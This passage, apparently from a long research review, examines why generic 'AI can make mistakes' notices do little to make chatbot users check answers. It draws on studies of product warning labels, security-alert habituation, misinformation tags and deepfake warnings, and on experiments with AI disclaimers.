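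Chatbot users also miss many of the errors they encounter. A driver notices a crash, but a parent who sends a letter containing an invented reference and hears nothing back will count the letter as a success. Suppose a user thinks the error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. After 20 answers with no errors, the user should lower that estimate to about 2.2%. But if the user would notice only a quarter of errors, 20 answers with no noticed errors should lower it only to about 4.5%. A user who forgets about unnoticed errors will lower the estimate to 2.2% and think this is justified. The warning "AI can make mistakes" does not prevent this, because it is true at either error rate.

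Experience also strongly shapes the precautions people take against other hazards. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. They also report that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. Bad drivers who speed and tailgate make trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill.

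*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), by the same researchers, argues that motorists go without seat belts because they think about one trip at a time, and the risk on a single trip is too low to worry them. It proposes that people consider the risk over many trips instead. Chatbot errors can be reframed the same way, since a 5% chance of an error in one answer becomes a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 answers. This seems less useful for chatbots, though, because fastening a seat belt takes a moment, whereas checking 20 answers takes 20 times as long as checking one. The longer view therefore does not make any single check more worthwhile.

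If safe experience is the main obstacle, a warning should work best before someone's first question and worst on longtime users. This differs from habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. Here, repeated good answers would weaken the effect of even a warning the user had never seen. The obvious remedy is to expose people to some errors, which is the purpose of training that includes practice in catching them.

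### Judging a chatbot as one would a person

People's abilities tend to go together. A colleague who can clearly explain the research on teenagers' sleep has probably read some of it, and one who lists nine real papers is unlikely to invent a tenth. These inferences are sensible for a colleague but fail for a chatbot, which can summarize the research well and still make up one of the references.

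Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected almost 19,000 judgments, across 79 tasks, of how people's beliefs about one question changed after they saw how a person or a model had answered another. They compared those beliefs with what language models could do. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would choose to give them. People had more reason to trust a stronger model, and they sometimes trusted it on questions it got wrong. The models in that study are now long out of date, so its results are little guide to how often current systems surprise their users.

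A more recent experiment concerns a narrower generalization, from a system's record to a single judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a fictitious AI's verdict on whether the account was true. The AI was 89% accurate for some participants and 54% accurate for others, and people followed the more accurate one more often. Relying on a system's record is reasonable when every case is of the same type, but it would mislead someone who judged a chatbot's references by its record on summaries. The experiment did not test that situation.

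This explanation suggests that warnings should contradict what people would expect of a person. The parent would learn more from "This assistant can summarize a field well and still invent a reference" than from "this assistant may be wrong about obscure topics", because people also get obscure topics wrong. We can also infer a risk of too much distrust. Someone who sees a chatbot fail at an easy sum may conclude that it is bad at everything, as they might with a person, and reject good answers on other subjects.

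### Taking statements as true

People may also never ask whether an answer is true. In truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed for lies between people, listeners assume honesty until something makes them doubt it. As Loconte and colleagues summarize the theory, this assumption is usually correct because most people rarely lie. Strong triggers for doubt include a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from a third party. Clare and Levine (2019) found that people seldom thought about whether a speaker was truthful unless someone prompted them. Blanchard and colleagues think this may apply to AI advisors, because their users are usually trying to finish a task, not judge whether a claim is true.

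The truth default seems better understood as people's starting state than as a fifth explanation. It explains why people don't already doubt, but not why a notice fails to make them doubt. Under the theory, warnings can end the default, and an AI notice is a kind of warning. The other explanations suggest that this warning is too weak because it names no error, comes at no particular moment and contradicts a long run of good answers.

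The theory does lead to one prediction of its own. If people fail to check only because they never think to ask whether an answer is true, then putting the question "Is this true?" beside it should help, even with no information about likely errors. The other explanations give less reason to expect the question to help much, because the parent could consider it, find nothing odd in the list of references and carry on.

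Loconte and colleagues also found that people can resist a warning about one particular statement. The more confident the AI was, the more its users departed from its verdict, especially when it called an account a lie. Their changes made the results worse than the AI's alone, or no better. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their ability to detect lies, and suggest that the tendency to assume others are truthful and the social cost of calling someone a liar also contributed. That social cost would not deter the parent from accusing a chatbot, so a flag on reference 7 might meet less resistance.

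### Where the remedies differ

Each explanation implies a different change to the parent's notice.

| If the main problem is that | This should help | This should help less |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has named the error | Naming several common and varied failures | Larger type or sterner wording |
| Nothing prompts the check | "If you see a reference, search for its title" | A longer list of failures with no action attached |
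| Experience has been safe | A warning before first use, or practice with real errors | A new notice after months of good answers |
| Users judge the chatbot as they would a person | Saying that it can do one task well and fail at a related one | A single figure for overall accuracy |

Researchers could find out why a notice fails by asking users questions before changing it. A user who cannot name any ways a chatbot fails needs to learn some. If a user readily names invented references as a failure but has never checked whether a reference exists, repeating the warning will add nothing, and a cue or a quicker way to check is more likely to help. If new users respond to a notice but longtime users ignore it even the first time they see it, the more likely cause is that longtime users have used the chatbot without trouble. If reading a well-written summary lowers a user's estimate of the chance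 that a reference is invented, the user is probably judging the chatbot as they would a person.

The remedies can also conflict. A varied list of failures helps keep users from overlooking causes that would otherwise go unnamed, but they can hardly rehearse a separate plan for each item. A single instruction to look up references is easier to remember and follow, but it doesn't prompt users to check whether a paper's finding is reported correctly.

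## What tests of product labels, security alerts and misinformation notices found

Researchers tested warnings on power tools, alcohol and cigarettes for decades before chatbots appeared. Some compared a general warning with a detailed one, and a few watched what people did instead of asking what they would do.

### A general label and an explicit one

The experiment closest to an AI notice, reported in *On-product Warnings as Reminders* (Smith, 2010), had 187 psychology students install a memory chip in an old Apple Macintosh. Each student first had either 15 seconds or five minutes with pages from the manual, which gave three precautions: unplug the power cord, flip out a support foot, and wear a wrist strap that discharges static electricity. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students installed the chip without the manual.

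Some students found a general label inside the machine with the words "Incorrect installation can damage your computer". Others found an explicit label that listed and pictured the three precautions, a copy of that label blurred beyond reading, or no label.

| Label in the machine | Unplugged the cord | Flipped out the foot | Wore the strap | Precautions taken, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 44.4% | 17.6% | 1.05 |
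| General | 28.9% | 42.5% | 8.7% | 0.80 |
| Explicit, blurred | 48.1% | 55.6% | 16.7% | 1.20 |
| Explicit | 80.2% | 69.2% | 34.9% | 1.84 |

The general label did no better than no label. Students who had it took slightly fewer precautions, though that difference could be due to chance. They had probably seen the label, because in a pilot run everyone who had one reported noticing it.

The explicit label worked much better than the general one, but detail was not the only difference between them. The explicit label also had pictures, matched a label in the manual, and listed what to do, so students could follow it without thinking about static electricity. The blurred label offers a partial check on these other differences. Nobody could read it, yet more students unplugged the cord with it than with the general label. Smith thinks the familiar layout may have reminded students of the manual.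 However, the blurred label did little better than no label, so most of its advantage over the general label may be due to how poorly the general label did.

Even well-informed people often skipped the precaution. Only 52% of students who had five minutes with the manual and then had the explicit label in front of them wore the strap, even though it was lying beside the machine. The strap was awkward to attach, and many students said they doubted that the old computer still worked. In the checking rule's terms, c was high and L was close to zero.

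Smith also asked the students afterward to list the important steps. Among the students who saw no label, 66% listed unplugging the cord, although only 43% had done it. Part of that gap arose because the experimenter had shown students who got stuck how to unplug the machine.

### Noticing, understanding and acting

A label can succeed at one step and fail at the next. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 243 results from 66 articles, reports a separate effect for each step. It also separates labels that ask people to use a product less or stop using it from labels that ask them to use it safely. The effects are correlations. A correlation of zero means the label made no difference, and squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in the outcome that the label accounts for.

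| Outcome | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels asking for safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Comprehension | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgment | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behavior | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Labels about cutting down account for about 3% of the variation in behavior, and safe-use labels for about 15%. Safe-use labels also affect behavior more than judgment, so people can apparently follow a label without changing their opinion of the danger much, as some of Smith's students may have done.

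The larger figure, for safe-use labels, may not apply to AI notices, even though they also ask for safe use. A typical safe-use label names an action, such as wearing gloves, whereas "Check important information" names no particular check. Labels also worked better when a wider communication campaign had prepared people for them (a correlation of 0.49). OpenAI's help page on invented references could prepare people for a notice if more of them read it.

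There is reasonably good evidence that specific wording helps people understand a warning. Andrews (2011), in *Warnings and Disclosures*, a chapter in a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, reviews nearly six decades of research and reports that people understand general advice such as "read the label" or "consult your doctor" less well than more specific information. Andrews cautions against making a disclosure longer to make it more specific, because people understand disclosures of ten words or fewer better than longer ones. *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information* found that when a label had more text about risks, people remembered less about how to use the product.

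AI companies could avoid this problem, at least when warning about a single failure. The warning "This assistant sometimes invents references that look real" is eight words long, one more than ChatGPT's current notice. A list of different failures would be harder to fit.

Making a label easier to notice doesn't necessarily make it easier to understand. Andrews summarizes a meta-analysis by Argo and Main (2004) of more than 44 studies. Vivid design and placement on the product increased attention, but none of the features they examined affected comprehension. On this evidence, the larger notice that Google tested under AI Overviews would catch more people's attention but leave them no better informed. Andrews also writes that people comply more when compliance is more burdensome, which is probably a mistake.

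Warnings may also have the least effect on the people who most need them. According to Andrews, frequent drinkers know the warnings on alcohol but find them less believable than occasional drinkers do. Six months after the US label appeared, lighter drinkers among pregnant women had cut their consumption slightly. If AI notices work the same way, they will mostly affect people who rarely use a chatbot and so encounter few of its errors.

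### Naming the harm and naming the cause

A label can also give more detail about the consequences. In *Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings*, Laughery, Rowe-Hallbert and colleagues (1991) distinguished explicitness (how specifically a label describes an injury) from severity (how bad the injury is). If an experiment replaces "may be harmful" with "can blind you" and people then put on goggles, either the added explicitness or the added severity could be the reason.

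Explicit warning labels tend to make a product seem more dangerous. Vaubel (1991), in *Purchase intentions for products as related to preferences for explicitness in warnings*, ran four experiments on whether they also affect which products people prefer to buy. People generally preferred common products with vaguer labels, although for many products the level of detail made little difference. With fictitious products, they overwhelmingly preferred explicit labels, perhaps because people with no experience of a product want to know how it could harm them and suspect that a vague label hides something. An AI company might therefore lose few customers by describing the failures of an unfamiliar new feature, and could even gain some.

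However, a warning that spelled out the consequence would be of little use to the parent, who already knows that a false reference would embarrass them in front of the school board but doesn't know which reference is false.

Until August 2018, California's Proposition 65 labels, the "wolf or puppy" warnings discussed earlier, did not have to name the chemical they warned about. Since then, the standard label has had to name at least one chemical and include a yellow warning triangle and the address of a state website. California also allowed a shorter label that named no chemical.

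The new label names the chemical that causes the risk but doesn't show how large the risk is. Someone who reads that a lamp can expose them to lead still doesn't know how much lead, or whether washing their hands afterward would be enough. The same chemical can be a serious hazard in one product and a trivial one in another, and shoppers still can't tell which from the label. A change in sales after 2018 would also be weak evidence about the effect of naming the chemical, because the triangle and the website were introduced at the same time.

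### Warnings that people see every day

Proposition 65 labels are so common that Californians may stop noticing them, and a regular chatbot user sees the same notice many times a day. Research suggests that people do stop noticing warnings about familiar products. One study that Smith reviews found that women who had used tampons before were less likely to notice the product's warning about toxic shock syndrome. Another found that long-time pool owners were less likely to notice warning signs beside a pool.

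How dangerous a product seems also matters. Godfrey and colleagues (1983), as described by Smith, asked people how likely they were to look for a warning on various household products. For mildly hazardous products such as dishwashing detergent, people who knew the product better were less likely to look (a correlation of −0.50). For pesticides and turpentine, the researchers found no significant relationship. Most people probably see chatbots as only mildly hazardous, so those who know them better may also be less likely to look for warnings.

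These studies do not isolate habituation, because a pool owner may ignore the sign after years of safe swimming rather than from seeing it repeatedly. Computer security alerts allow a cleaner test, since people see the same alert many times and researchers can record each response.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week, though it partly recovered between days.

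The brain scans alone would not prove much, because a weaker response to a box one has already read may be an efficient use of attention. Vance and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks went by, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

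An AI company could easily vary the look of its notice, and more users would probably keep noticing it. That may not be enough, since Smith's students noticed the general label but took no extra precautions. Varying the content might help more. The notice could mention invented references one day and misreported findings the next, so users would hear of several failures without reading a long list. These experiments did not test that idea, and a user might see one reminder on a day they needed the other.

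### General notices and tags on single items

Research on misinformation has paid more attention than research on product labels to what a warning does to belief in accurate information.

*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which general warnings reduced trust in true news as well as false. One of these, by Clayton and colleagues (2020), compared participants who read a general warning about misleading articles on social media with others who saw individual headlines tagged "Disputed" or "Rated false". The general warning modestly lowered belief in false headlines, but also lowered belief in true ones. The tags lowered belief in the false headlines they were attached to, "Rated false" more than "Disputed", and did not change belief in untagged headlines.

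Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme found a similar drawback in an experiment with 1,305 Americans, as Lubag (2024) reports in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*. People who had seen either misinformation or warnings about it rated accurate news as less credible, while people who had seen fact-checks did not. The researchers describe the change as a shift from the truth default to a "deception bias". The previous section left in doubt whether AI notices can make people stop assuming that what they read is true. A general warning can do this, but it also makes people suspicious of accurate news.

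Labels on individual items have a better record. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reviews research on labels for posts that fact-checkers have judged inaccurate, and concludes that these labels reduce both belief in the posts and their spread. But labels could still mislead people about unlabeled items. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people take the absence of a label as a sign of accuracy. The user who stopped checking calculations because the company had warned only about citations made the same inference. Clayton and colleagues did not find this effect, so it evidently doesn't always occur.

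A warning can also be specific about the reader's own mistakes. People often keep using a claim in their reasoning even when they remember that it was retracted. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) tested whether warnings reduce this effect. Participants read an account of an event that included a claim and, later, its retraction. Beforehand, some read a general warning that the media do not always check facts before publishing them, while others read a specific warning that explained in detail how retracted claims continue to influence people. The specific warning reduced reliance on the claim more than the general one did, but did not eliminate it. In a further experiment, combining the specific warning with a plausible alternative explanation of the event reduced reliance further but still did not eliminate it.

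Neither warning identified the false claim. The specific warning described a kind of error, though one in the reader's reasoning rather than in the source. This is some evidence that describing a kind of error can help more than saying that errors happen, even when nobody has flagged the particular error.

A warning may still work after people have seen false information. Blank and Launay pooled 25 studies of eyewitness memory in which people received false information about an event and were warned about it only later. On average, the warning cut the effect of the false information on their accounts to less than half. If this applies to chatbots, a warning that appears when the parent is about to copy the reference list into the letter would not be too late.

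### Finding the fake video

Deepfakes are videos made or altered with AI to show people doing or saying things they never did or said. Lewis and colleagues tested whether people could spot one among short clips of the actor Tom Cruise. Among participants who got no warning, 34.1% of those who watched five real clips reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 32.9% of those whose clips included a deepfake.

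About a third of the participants had heard of deepfakes before, so they already knew what a general warning would have told them. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but the researchers found no significant evidence that they reported it more often when a deepfake was there. Knowing about deepfakes seems to have made them more suspicious but no better at telling when one was present.

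Another 365 people watched the set with the deepfake after reading that at least one of the five clips was fake. Only 21.6% picked the deepfake alone as fake, while 45% picked more than one clip and so rejected at least one real one. Among people who picked a single clip, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the 20% expected from guessing.

That scoring is strict. As Lewis and colleagues point out, someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time will get all five right only about 12% of the time. The parent has a similar problem with ten references. If they could tell by eye whether each one was real or invented with 90% accuracy, they would judge all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

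The experiment shows that many people who know an error is present still can't find it by looking. Unlike the parent, who can search for a title, the participants couldn't search for the original clips. The experiment doesn't measure how much the warning helped, because Lewis and colleagues asked the unwarned groups a different question.

### Believing the warning and using the video anyway

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared two warnings that differed almost only in whether they identified a particular video as fake. In one of their three experiments, 275 people in the United States learned about a fictional official, John Carter, and most of them watched a video in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. The video was either real footage of an actor or a deepfake with another actor's face. Before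 the video, participants saw no warning, a generic warning to be aware that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Both warnings included the same definition of a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which background noise hid the confession.

Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes). The table gives the results for the deepfake and the control video.

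| Video and warning | Carter is guilty | Video is a deepfake | Thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 0.27 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, generic warning | 0.73 | 0.18 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 1.88 | 47.1% |
| Control, confession hidden | −0.29 | 0.00 | 10.4% |

Only the specific warning made people more likely to think the video was fake, yet the two warnings lowered ratings of guilt by almost the same amount. Researchers who recorded only those ratings might have concluded that the extra detail was useless. But each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in guilt ratings. Fewer people relied on the video after the specific warning than after the generic one, but with groups this small, that difference could be due to chance.

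The generic warning also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, although it did not make them think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic deepfake warnings for this reason. A specific warning can do similar harm when it is wrong. People who read that the real video was a deepfake before watching it gave an average guilt rating of 1.29. A chatbot that flagged a genuine reference as invented might likewise persuade some users to discard it.

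Many people who accepted the warning still relied on the video when judging guilt. Across the three experiments, 129 people saw a warning, watched a deepfake and then rated it as fake. About half of them, 64, still gave its content as a reason for thinking the person guilty. The result was similar in the third experiment, where the offense was much milder: a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat.

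The fictional setting may account for some of this. The video was almost the only information participants had about the person, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out.

The participants' explanations also suggest that a warning can prompt people to look for flaws. Of the 28 people in the second experiment who read the specific warning and thought the deepfake was fake, 43% mentioned the warning as a reason, while 71% mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. The warning may have led them to expect defects and so to look for them. An invented reference can look perfect, so inspecting the parent's list in the same way would often fail.

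Spearing and colleagues repeated the test with a different story and about 250 people in each group. In their deepfake, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was "likely to be false" lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who saw the warning and the video still gave higher ratings than people who saw neither. In a second experiment, a voiceover described the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, but the voiceover and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

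Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves the story without a culprit, and that people fill the gap with the accusation. That would explain why an alternative explanation helped in the experiment by Ecker and colleagues. It might also explain why the parent deletes reference 7 but keeps the sentence that cited it. Removing the sentence would leave a gap in the letter's argument, and the parent has nothing else to fill it.

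In *Combating deepfakes*, Zheng, Gui and Ou (2026) showed 317 social media users in China deepfake content with warning labels that differed in color and in how concrete the wording was. Concrete wording made people less inclined to engage with the content and more inclined to verify it, but the effect on verification appeared with red labels and not with white ones. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that improved the wording of its notice but left it in small gray type might see little change. However, the study measured only what people intended to do, and people often fail to carry out such intentions.

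### What carries over to chatbots

Most product hazards stay the same from one use to the next. The Macintosh had the same cord and the same risk of static each time someone opened it, so one label could stay accurate. A chatbot may invent a reference in one answer, misreport a finding in the next and make no errors in the ten after that. Its maker can't warn users in advance where the errors will be, and a warning based on tests of one model may be out of date once a new model replaces it.

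The right precaution is also easier to predict for a product than for a chatbot. Unplugging the cord works whether or not the user understands electricity. With a chatbot, the right check depends on the answer. The user needs to search for a reference, redo a calculation on a calculator, and at least look at the paper to check a claim about its findings. A notice could name one of these checks, as Smith's explicit label named its three precautions, but that check would fit only some answers.

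The tags and specific deepfake warnings have a different limitation. They reported the result of a check that someone had made before the reader saw the headline or video. No fact-checker reads the parent's summary before it appears on the screen. Software could flag reference 7 in the same way, but a misreported finding would be much harder for it to catch. The success of "Rated false" is therefore evidence for flagging errors that a company has found, but weak evidence on whether it helps to warn users of errors they must find themselves.

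The drawbacks of general warnings probably apply to AI notices too, because they depend on how people respond to repetition and blanket suspicion, and an AI notice involves both. Habituation may be an even greater problem for chatbots. A security alert usually stops people until they click something, while a chatbot's footnote requires no response, so users may never pay it much attention.

Most participants in the misinformation studies could only decide how far to believe what they had seen, whereas chatbot users can check what they are told. The parent can look up each reference in a library catalog. Finding one confirms that the paper exists, but the parent still has to check the next reference on the list.

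## Experiments with "AI can make mistakes" notices

Experiments on notices about AI mistakes have had mixed results. In several, the notice had little or no effect on what the researchers measured, but in a few, people became somewhat better at telling bad answers from good ones. The measures also differed, with some researchers recording whether people followed an AI's advice and others asking how accurate or credible a text seemed.

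### Following or rejecting advice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that always argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. For half the students, the advice came with a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

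Students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio for a change was 1.09 (1 would mean no difference), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. The trial therefore can't rule out that the notice halved the rate of changes from 15.3% to roughly 8%, or doubled it to roughly 32%. The interval is so wide because the students made only about 560 decisions and changed fewer than 90 of them. "No detectable effect" would be a fairer summary than the title's "fail".

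Kıyak and colleagues think the notice had no effect because the students already gave ChatGPT's answers so little weight that a warning couldn't lower it much further, which they call a behavioral floor. Their evidence is the weight of advice, a measure that is 0 when people keep their own answer and 1 when they adopt the adviser's. It averaged 0.15 in this trial, compared with 0.30 in a meta-analysis of earlier research.

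That comparison may exaggerate the students' resistance. People estimating a number can move part of the way toward an adviser's figure, but a student choosing between two diagnoses can only switch or stay, so one who became much less sure but stayed would score zero. A rate of 15% also leaves some room to fall. The students without the notice may already have seen it many times on ChatGPT itself, in which case the trial measured the effect of seeing it once more.

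The trial also can't show whether the notice helps people catch errors. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so neither following nor rejecting the AI's advice was a mistake. One result hinted at more critical reading. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

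Peters and Scharlau used tasks with right answers and a more forceful warning. They ran four experiments, two in a laboratory with 61 people and two online with 70. In two, participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. In the others, they judged whether pictures of faces, objects and scenes were photographs or AI-generated images. Everyone sorted 216 images alone, then another 216 in a second session with advice from a pretend AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90%.

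Before the second session, the researchers told both groups that the AI was very good at the task but could make some errors. They told one group to use its advice. They told the other group that some errors might be obvious to a human, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. Since both groups received a general warning, the experiments tested the effect of adding an appeal for skepticism.

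The instruction given to the skeptical group seems to have slightly reduced the benefit of good AI advice without protecting people much from bad advice. Peters and Scharlau used d-prime to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart. With the AI's advice, d-prime rose by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the skeptical group. When the advice was right, the skeptical group gained about 0.13 less than the neutral group. When the advice was wrong, it lowered d-prime by 0.64 in the skeptical group and 0.68 in the neutral group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

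The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence that the instruction didn't help. The overall difference was tiny, and the two groups accepted the AI's advice about equally often. Results also varied across the four experiments. The skeptical group did better in the laboratory version of the shapes task and worse in the online version, and Peters and Scharlau have no explanation for the reversal.

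Participants did notice when the AI's accuracy fell well below 75%. They reported less trust and more distrust, and these ratings didn't recover when the accuracy did. But the participants' performance returned to its earlier level, which suggests that they were using the advice as before, even though they trusted the AI less.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) found a more favorable result on one of two tasks. They recruited 400 people in the United States to answer two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice at random from good and bad versions, so its quality did not reflect GPT-4o's actual ability.

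One group saw the advice alone. A second saw advice that always ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw colored highlighting on words that the model was less certain of. A fourth saw the argument for an answer but had to work out the answer for themselves.

The table shows over-reliance and under-reliance for each group. It covers only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the jars, "followed" means the person moved their answer more than halfway toward the AI's number.

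| What the advice came with | LSAT: followed bad advice | LSAT: rejected good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: rejected good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw highlighting or an implicit answer followed bad advice less often, but they also followed good advice less often. Only the disclaimer reduced both the following of bad advice and the rejection of good advice. In the signal detection terms used earlier, d-prime for telling bad advice from good was about 0.26 with no addition and 0.70 with the disclaimer. On the jars, by the same calculation, it was about 0.56 without the disclaimer and 0.57 with it, so the disclaimer made people warier of all advice but no better at judging it.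 Under looser or stricter definitions of "followed", d-prime on the jars rises somewhat with the disclaimer, but Bo and colleagues found no significant improvement in their own combined measure under any of the three definitions they reported.

The LSAT result is promising, but the evidence is weak and comes from two questions. The fall in under-reliance could be due to chance, and the fall in over-reliance was only borderline significant. The combined measure was the only one of 12 such comparisons to improve significantly, and one such result could easily occur by chance. People who saw the disclaimer also didn't answer significantly more questions correctly than people who saw the advice alone.

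The disclaimer urged participants to verify the advice, but the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think it over again.

The disclaimer did seem to affect confidence. On the LSAT questions, people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good. No other group showed that pattern. Across all groups combined, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the AI than after right ones.

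In an earlier classroom study, Bo and a different group of colleagues reported that students relied less on a chatbot tutor's incorrect guidance when its replies included a disclaimer. The disclaimers appeared during the conversation, which the researchers suggest makes them less repetitive and predictable than a fixed line. A classroom is closer to ordinary use than a paid online task, because students have their own reasons to want the right answer. However, the drop in over-reliance doesn't by itself show whether students also rejected more of the tutor's correct guidance.

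### Judging what a text claims

The best evidence in favor of a general notice comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 419 people 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications ("minor hallucinations"), and six contained blatant ones ("major hallucinations"). In one example, the correct answer was "white". The minor version changed this to pale violet, and the major version changed it to neon green and called the color a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide".

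About half the participants saw a tag on every answer that was closely based on ChatGPT's 2023 notice about "people, places, or facts". Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a hallucination as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

| Type of answer | Average rating without the tag | Average rating with the tag | Detected without the tag | Detected with the tag |
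|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Major hallucination | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The tag made people more doubtful of false answers without changing their opinion of true ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. In the misinformation studies in the previous section, by contrast, general warnings also lowered belief in accurate news. But the improvement was small. A person who saw 12 hallucinations detected about one more with the tag than without it, and still missed more than half.

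The hallucinations may also have been unusually easy to doubt. Nahar and colleagues produced them by asking ChatGPT to add fabrications to correct answers. When asked why they had judged content to be hallucinated, 71% of participants mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% mentioned logical errors, and about as many mentioned a lack of common sense. The parent's seventh reference has none of these faults. It resembles a minor hallucination more than a major one, and participants detected fewer than a third of the minor ones even with the tag.

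The tag had less effect on what people did with the answers. Participants who saw it clicked "dislike" on more of the false answers, but they liked and shared false answers about as often as everyone else. Nahar and colleagues point out that people share things for reasons other than accuracy. The parent's letter is different, because accuracy is the whole reason for citing research in it. But the result still shows that a notice can lower people's opinion of a false answer without stopping them from passing it on.

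*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between people's opinion of AI-generated information and its influence on them. In the first of two experiments, most of the 603 participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. A control group read an article about a retired radio host instead. Afterward, everyone rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

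Some participants saw the same ChatGPT notice as the medical students, but after the economics article. Others read a 174-word passage before the article that discredited AI as a source, explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate. The short notice had no significant effect on people's trust in AI or their agreement with the article. The evidence was clearer for agreement, where the data were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. The longer passage reduced trust in AI, but people who had read it were just as influenced by the article. Naming ChatGPT rather than a human as the article's author also made no significant difference.

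The second experiment, with 620 people, was closer to the parent's problem. ChatGPT had filled the new article with invented experts, conferences and statistics. The discrediting passage, now 301 words long, warned that AI tools can invent evidence, including statistics, quotes and research studies, and attribute it to real or fake experts, as ChatGPT had done here. Trust in AI fell again. Agreement with the article fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which wasn't statistically significant.

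That last result doesn't prove that the passage was useless, because an effect of that size can easily go undetected with groups of about 100 people. A 77-word correction after the article had a significant effect of 0.36 standard deviations, but the difference between the correction and the passage could be due to chance. The correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarized the criticisms of the theory. People who read both the passage and the correction had views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

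Spearing and colleagues suggest that the passage alone did so little because readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The readers had a reason to doubt the article but nothing to replace it with. Spearing and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kreps and colleagues in which a disclaimer made a news story less credible to Democrats only if the story suited their views, and to Republicans only if it didn't suit theirs.

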